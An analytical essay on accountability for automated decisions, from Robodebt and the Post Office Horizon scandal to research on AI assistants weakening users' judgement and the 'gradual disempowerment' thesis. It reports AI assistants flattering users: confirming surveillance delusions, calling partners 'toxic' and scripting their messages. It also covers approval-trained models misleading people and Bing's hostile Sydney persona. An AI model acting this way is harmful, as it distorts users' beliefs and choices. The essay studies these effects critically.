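Robodebt is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the averaging worked exactly as its designers intended and several officials had good reason to know that it was unlawful. People often tell Robodebt as a story about an algorithm, and the online system did sometimes count the same earnings twice or delete income that people had declared. But the commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called the scheme "crude and cruel". It criticised the haste, the eagerness to please ministers who wanted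 savings, and the politicians who had long portrayed people on welfare as cheats.

### Who paid

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government has since refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts.

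Robodebt caused years of fear that a refund doesn't make up for. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how mothers told the commission about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government settled a first class action for $112 million. In June 2026 a court approved another $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of this, an average of $3,800 each. They must be paid by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion.

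Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold liable the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each individual according to what they did. The settlements used the first method, which gets money to victims without anyone working out who was to blame. But the money comes from taxpayers, including the victims, and the officials lose nothing.

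Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest kind, and Robodebt shows how much work it takes. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, then referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption body referred nobody for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions that witnesses had made to its investigators.

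### The Post Office and its computer

Britain's Post Office relied on an accounting system made by Fujitsu, called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The people who ran local branches were liable under their contracts for missing money. Many made up the difference from their savings, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence.

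Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. By early 2026 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1.3 billion to over 10,000 claimants. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

Horizon's false shortfalls came from software faults, whereas Robodebt's false debts came mainly from a rule that officials had chosen. But in both cases an institution treated a computer's output as proof and left the accused person to disprove it without access to the records. The obvious legal remedy is to require whoever relies on the output to show that it is reliable.

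### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Many laws try to protect people from automated decisions by requiring a human being to check them. This works less well than it sounds.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong, and many radiologists deferred to them even though they could see the scans themselves. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

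A study of a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania is more encouraging. Staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Besides seeing the score, staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records.

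The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one group did better, but reviewers plausibly need information the machine did not use, enough time, and the authority to overrule it. An officer who saw only Robodebt's averaged figures would have approved the false debt in the example above because the arithmetic was correct, but a telephone call to the shop would have revealed the error.

In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He proposed that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. This seems right, and gathering the evidence would not be expensive, because an agency could slip known errors into its reviewers' caseload and count how many they catch.

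A reviewer with little control over a system can also end up taking the blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators criticised both her and Uber, citing the company's poor safety culture and its failure to guard against drivers getting bored. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

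### What EU law requires

The European Union has two main sets of rules on this, and only the older set fully applies as of December 2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a law authorises them, a contract makes them necessary, or the person has explicitly consented. In the last two cases, the person can give her side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

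An organisation could try to escape these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the agency that ran the check had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

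The newer AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but people who know about this bias can still fall into it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's part in a decision that seriously affects them.

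The EU postponed these high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation covers only the first group, so it is unlikely to help many people before December 2027. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on a few practices and a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

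Australia's royal commission wanted similar protections: a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the system works, and access for independent experts to its rules. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. Such a body could look at all the cases together and stop the system, whereas a successful individual appeal might again correct one debt and leave the system running.

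### A licence for machines

Even when people can explain and review a machine's decisions, there may be nobody to bear the consequences when it acts unexpectedly. List proposes that governments allow autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if the system is fit to be held responsible or someone has accepted full responsibility for it in advance.

To be fit in this sense, an agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, have the information it needs to do so, and control its own choices. List thinks a well-run company can qualify, since it has procedures for asking whether a plan is permissible, and he would demand the same of powerful companies before they receive a licence. For AI systems, he suggests a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. The systems or their legal representatives would also need money or insurance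 to pay compensation. If a useful system cannot meet the conditions, its owner or operator would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had not been careless.

Michael Da Silva replied in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022) that both halves of the proposal are mistaken. Nobody knows how to build a moral machine, and banning all others could keep out a medical system that makes fewer errors than doctors. Regulators can test such a system and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, whether or not it understands morality. Da Silva also thinks strict liability is unfair here. The gap exists because no one is fully to blame, so a law that puts all the blame on someone creates "too much responsibility". If a company has agreed to answer for its products, ordinary corporate liability applies, with no need for a special theory of AI.

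Da Silva's claim that AI able to reason at all was still largely conceptual is now out of date, since current systems can reason about a moral problem at length. But a system that gives a good justification may not have acted for that reason, and it has no money or career of its own to lose. It would therefore be unwise to excuse a company for a decision because its software apologised well.

The objection to strict liability is more serious. Suppose doctors miss 50 cancers in every 10,000 scans, and are careless in ten of those cases. An AI system misses only 30. If damages are $100,000 for each missed cancer, a hospital that relies on its doctors pays $1 million for their carelessness, while the maker of the AI system pays $3 million because it is liable for every miss. The safer method costs three times as much in damages, so some hospitals might not use it.

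Da Silva's alternative is a no-fault insurance scheme that compensates every injured patient without blaming anyone. This would remove the penalty on the safer method if it covered doctors' errors too. However, if every maker paid the same premium, none would save money by reducing its misses from 30 to 20, so premiums should rise with the harm a system causes. The scheme would then look a lot like strict liability with insurance, and the two sides would disagree mainly about whether paying implies blame. It need not, since a brewery can compensate a customer for an exploding bottle without admitting moral fault.

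Neither arrangement gives the patient an explanation. Many victims of Robodebt had their money back by 2021 but still wanted to know who had made the decision, and they found out only through a public inquiry. A compensation scheme should therefore include a duty to investigate what went wrong and publish the findings.

The EU is moving some way towards List's backup. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its revised rules on defective products cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a false debt.

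In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer and is not law. Such a rule could help someone if an AI agent emptied their bank account by mistake. It would not cover the averaging in a scheme like Robodebt, because the software's owners intended it.

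## Do AI assistants strengthen or weaken their users' own judgement?

If an AI agent empties someone's bank account by mistake, a court can calculate the loss. It is much harder to say what a woman has lost if she asks an AI assistant whether her partner is manipulative, accepts its answer and leaves him. The relationship may have been bad, or she may have ended a good one because the assistant agreed with her when she was having a bad day.

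Researchers have begun to look for such effects in real conversations and to test what people can do when they no longer have the assistant. Assistants usually improve the work people do with them, but people who let the assistant do the thinking often do worse afterwards on their own. Those who use it for explanations or practice mostly keep their skills and sometimes improve them.

### Beliefs, values and actions

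*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

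In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might press him into putting economic needs first, although he cares more about the forest. Or he might know the facts and what he values, but send the planners a comment drafted by the assistant that misstates his view. The last two cases come close to a loss of autonomy, since he would not endorse the result on reflection. The first case differs because someone who has been deceived can still wholeheartedly endorse what he is doing.

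The researchers could not directly observe what people valued from what they typed, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each effect. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

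| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs are rare, at about one in 1,300, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. If they were spread evenly across conversations, most people who have four conversations a day would have one within a year. They are probably concentrated among a smaller number of people in trouble, since the rates were higher when users seemed vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not check this because they did not follow individuals from one conversation to the next.

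The exact rates also depend on how well one AI model judges another's conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and small errors matter when severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, compared with the roughly 1,140 severe cases it found for beliefs.

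The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates contained a good deal of error. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5%), about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right that they were under surveillance, called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote their romantic messages for them, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users asked what to do, accepted the answer and came back for more instructions, and Claude seldom pushed them into this.

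### What "potential" leaves unmeasured

A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her own health. Sharma and colleagues point out that this gives the doctor the potential to disempower her, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor serves her interests. The same is true of Claude. A shy man who asks Claude to help word an apology may express his feelings better than he could have alone, but the transcript may look much like that of a man who no longer knows what he feels.

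In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that people had acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that they had taken an action that was not really theirs. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because someone who cuts off her sister on Claude's advice and regrets it a year later is unlikely to reopen the chat to say so.

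The study also has no comparison group. Without Claude, some of these people would have asked a friend who was just as ready to call their partner toxic, and others might have had nobody to ask. The researchers did not count the conversations that left people better informed or clearer about what they wanted.

AI can make some people's beliefs more accurate. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, whereas Claude did most damage to people's beliefs by agreeing with them.

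### Why approval is a poor guide

Users of Claude can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowering the user received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to approve, presumably because they still believed it.

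A company that trained its assistant only to win approval would therefore risk training it to mislead people in ways they like. To see whether this happens, the researchers tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply and picked the replies that the model scored highest. Selecting replies this way did not much change how often they were disempowering. So the incentive may be weaker than the raw ratings suggest, but this part of ordinary training does not remove the problem.

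In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users also complain about them less, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. The trend deserves watching, but it does not show that Claude itself became worse for its users.

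### What people can do afterwards

Experiments can show whether an assistant caused a change, because the researchers decide who gets one. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam that everyone took unaided. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they had little reason to change how they studied.

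The same can happen to adults at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical programmer without AI did better than roughly three-quarters of those with it. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

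The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and found six patterns in how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
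| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, the best scores may reflect the programmers' curiosity rather than their way of working. Everyone also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible. Someone who expected to maintain the code for years might try harder to understand it.

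*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes of use. In the better controlled of its two experiments on fractions, 585 people solved a series of problems, and about half of the people had an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. In a reading test with 168 people, the figures were 76% and 89%, and those who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others.

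In the fractions experiment, most of the loss came from people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so giving up may partly have been a sensible response to a dull task that had suddenly become harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

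Some losses seem to last. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by André Barcaui in which 120 students studied with or without a chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Help that leaves the work to the learner

Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a version of the chatbot that offered hints instead of solutions. These students solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, but did about as well on the exam. Changing only the model's instructions therefore removed most or all of the harm. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have overestimated how much the tutor helped students learn.

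Other trials have found gains. Fan reports one by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to take an average person past about five-sixths of the comparison group. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of this gain remained a week later. The gain was mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had used it to write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

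Beginners sometimes need to hear what to do, so an assistant shouldn't always hold back. Fan reports that Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students for a semester and found that those whose AI feedback told them what to fix had almost three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only questions to reflect on. A combination of the two worked best.

Designers are also building systems for learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a small trial with bar-examination material in which people who worked through simulated scenarios improved by 0.56 standard deviations more than people with an ordinary assistant. Their advantage over people who used a chatbot set up to teach was smaller and could have been due to chance.

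Fan argues that nobody yet knows whether AI is making the population as a whole more or less skilled. The experiments that test people without AI involve at most about a thousand participants. AI companies have millions of conversations but no test results for the people who had them.

### Doctors with and without AI

An exam tests what a student can do alone, but a patient cares mainly about whether the doctor and the equipment together find the disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support for reading breast scans raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44%.

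During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 40.4% of patients when working without the software and in 54.8% when using it. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the rate rose from 46.6% to 59.1%.

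In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. HMP Global Learning Network gives the margin of error for this fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

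A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% afterwards. Only the rise during use was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

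Both results could be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have been relying on a warning that did not come, a habit that might fade if the software were permanently removed. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń found. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with the software later did better without it.

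Suppose the software adds 12 percentage points to detection when it is on, and doctors who are used to it lose 6 when it is off. A hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used the software for more than a third of its patients. The figures come from different hospitals, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a loss of unaided skill is not enough reason to remove a useful tool. Hospitals would still have reason to test doctors without the tool from time to time, and to worry about what happens when it breaks down.

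Doctors can also trust AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Do assistants try to support their users?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models for six behaviours that might help people stay in charge of their decisions. For each behaviour, one model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users and another marked the replies.

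| Desired behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out something important | 24% |
| Respects the user's values | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42% |
| Corrects misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
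| Encourages learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Keeps social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

Some of these scores are debatable. A man who asks whether to take a job may want a frank opinion, and an assistant that refuses to give one does not obviously respect his agency. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed, and the AI marker's scores were closer to their average than individual people's scores were.

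The learning test is harder to dismiss because the imaginary students had asked not to be told the answer, and the typical reply explained every step and then gave the answer.

No company did best at everything. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving decisions to the user (60%) and lowest on respecting unusual values (25%), while models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 18% and 52%. Newer models were not reliably better: Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 13%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants. The test also uses single messages, whereas the worst conversations Sharma and colleagues found often ran to dozens of exchanges.

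### When losing a skill matters

Most people today cannot spin wool, ride a horse or find their way by the stars, and few of them feel less free for it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who switches from the stars to GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

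This seems right, but it covers more skills than it first appears to, because people need some skill to check the tool. A programmer who has never learned to find errors cannot tell whether the code an assistant gives her is safe, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors. Many older tools are easier to check. A sailor with a faulty GPS receiver, for example, can see that the harbour is not where the receiver shows it.

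Some skills matter because others build on them. An accountant who has forgotten how to add fractions loses little by using a calculator, but a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra and may not find out that she would have enjoyed engineering. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions and reading, and it suggests that schools should be stricter about AI than offices are.

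Other skills are worth keeping in case the tool fails, though not everyone has to keep them. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. A hospital could likewise have some of its doctors regularly work without AI.

The skill of judging one's own life is different because nobody else can maintain it for us. Someone who has asked an assistant about every quarrel with her partner for five years may have no independent sense of how her partner treats her to compare with its answers. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own view before consulting AI, then treat its answer as one piece of evidence. A person asking about a quarrel could do the same by writing down what she thinks first.

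## Would institutions still serve people they no longer needed?

People's influence outside their homes depends partly on whether companies and governments have reason to take notice of them. At present, these institutions need people's work, spending and taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI made all of these unnecessary.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI replaces their participation. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled or deceived anyone and each did exactly what its owner asked.

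### The argument in six claims

AI researchers usually say that software is "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies, and make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
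3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of alignment will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence each other, so a loss of alignment in one can spread.
6. If several systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

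The argument rests mostly on the distinction between explicit alignment, such as voting, and implicit alignment, which comes from institutions needing people. A government that lets its people starve will soon have weak soldiers, empty offices and little tax revenue, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than votes, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

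The first claim is easy to dispute. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defends it by noting that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. That is true on average, but a system can make people richer without giving them much say in it. 80,000 Hours also says that it is very uncertain about how likely the scenarios are.

### Wages and spending

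About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because she also does useful work. If AI did her job more cheaply, she would lose her wages, and companies would have less reason to make what she wants.

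Kulveit and colleagues describe the 60% share as remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower official measure, covering American businesses outside farming, fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in 2025. Much of that fall came before modern AI, and consumer spending did not fall with it. People also live on pensions, benefits, dividends and loans, so their spending can hold up for a long time while wages shrink as a share of income.

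Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative" disempowerment. Suppose a family's income grows by 2% a year in an economy that grows by 10%. After 30 years the family is 81% richer, but its share of national income has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. By then, most of the economy might be building computers for purposes unrelated to people. In the "absolute" version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford some necessities.

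Competition would push firms in this direction whether or not their managers liked it. The law adds to the pressure, because employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions for people but not for programs. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

People might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so a decade of good pay would be weak evidence against the argument.

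### Ideas that no longer need believers

Customs and beliefs have always depended on people to pass them on. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limits the harm an idea can do, because an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea after it had ruined most of its human followers.

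Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of later models' training data. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but software had helped pass on a pattern that nobody designed.

People could also lose influence over culture even while their own art flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now reach wide audiences even though their cultures have little influence within modern states.

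*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as proof that machines have already radicalised politics, but the evidence is mixed. Around the 2020 US election, researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in how polarised those users were. The experiment could not detect effects on society as a whole, but it is a reason to doubt that culture must come first, as is the fact that wages could fall without any change in people's values.

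### A state that lives on AI

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need helped make states more responsive.

Imagine a country that taxes wages at 30% and the profits of AI companies at 20%, and taxes nothing else. AI doubles the country's income but takes over most of the work.

| Per year | Before AI | After AI |
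|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000bn | $2,000bn |
| Wages | $600bn | $200bn |
| AI companies' profits | $0 | $1,200bn |
| Tax on wages | $180bn | $60bn |
| Tax on AI profits | $0 | $240bn |
| Total revenue | $180bn | $300bn |
| Effect of a 10% change in wages | $18bn (10% of revenue) | $6bn (2%) |
| Effect of a 10% change in AI profits | $0 | $24bn (8%) |

The government is much richer, but it has less financial reason to care how its citizens are doing. Suppose better schools would cost $10 billion a year and raise wages by 10%. Before AI, they would bring in $18 billion a year in government revenue, but afterwards they would bring in only $6 billion and lose money. The government might still pay for them because voters want them. Similarly, a strike that cuts wages by 10% would cost the government a tenth of its revenue before AI but only a fiftieth afterwards, unless it also stopped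 the AI companies.

The government also could not go back to funding itself by taxing wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the maximum share of national income that taxes on work can raise. The maximum is L/(1 + εL), where L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxes shrink the taxable work. With ε at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of income when labour's share is 60% to 9.5% when it is 10%. In the example, 9.5% of income is $190 billion, well short of the $300 billion the government now spends.

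Some countries might be unable to tax AI at all. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that where people use AI from foreign companies, ordinary corporate tax has "an almost empty base", because the profits leave the country. A levy on the revenue AI companies earn there would work better. Irwin and colleagues propose a similar surcharge on each sale of AI services to final users. This would give a government some reason to want people to be able to afford AI services, though less if the government had given them the money.

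States depend on people for more than taxes. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that expects refusals will be more careful about its orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated police and soldiers would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Laws drafted by AI might also become too complicated for citizens, or even politicians, to understand.

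### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call these rentier states.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the data and found that this held only until the 1970s. Since about 1980, oil wealth has made autocracies much less likely to become democracies. The change makes sense if government income from oil matters more than the oil itself, because in the 1970s many governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

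Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, tested this more directly with better data on what governments collect. They found that the make-up of government revenue, not how much a country's resources earned, had a large effect on democracy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on this link, since AI profits would affect a government in the same way only if they reached its treasury.

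However, the comparison supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. It suggests that money from outside the population helps autocrats stay in power, but it doesn't show that an established democracy collapses when it gets such money. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is.

Oil-funded governments can also be generous. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and gives them free health care and schooling. But in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years, and citizens could do little about it. Their comfort, much like that of the slave with the easygoing master, lasts only as long as their ruler chooses.

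The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to guard the palace and run the ministries. It is also a poor guide because governments usually own their oil and oil fields cannot move abroad, while private companies own most AI and might relocate. A government that depended on taxes from these companies would have to keep them happy, so people might lose influence to the companies' owners before they lost it to any machine.

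### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

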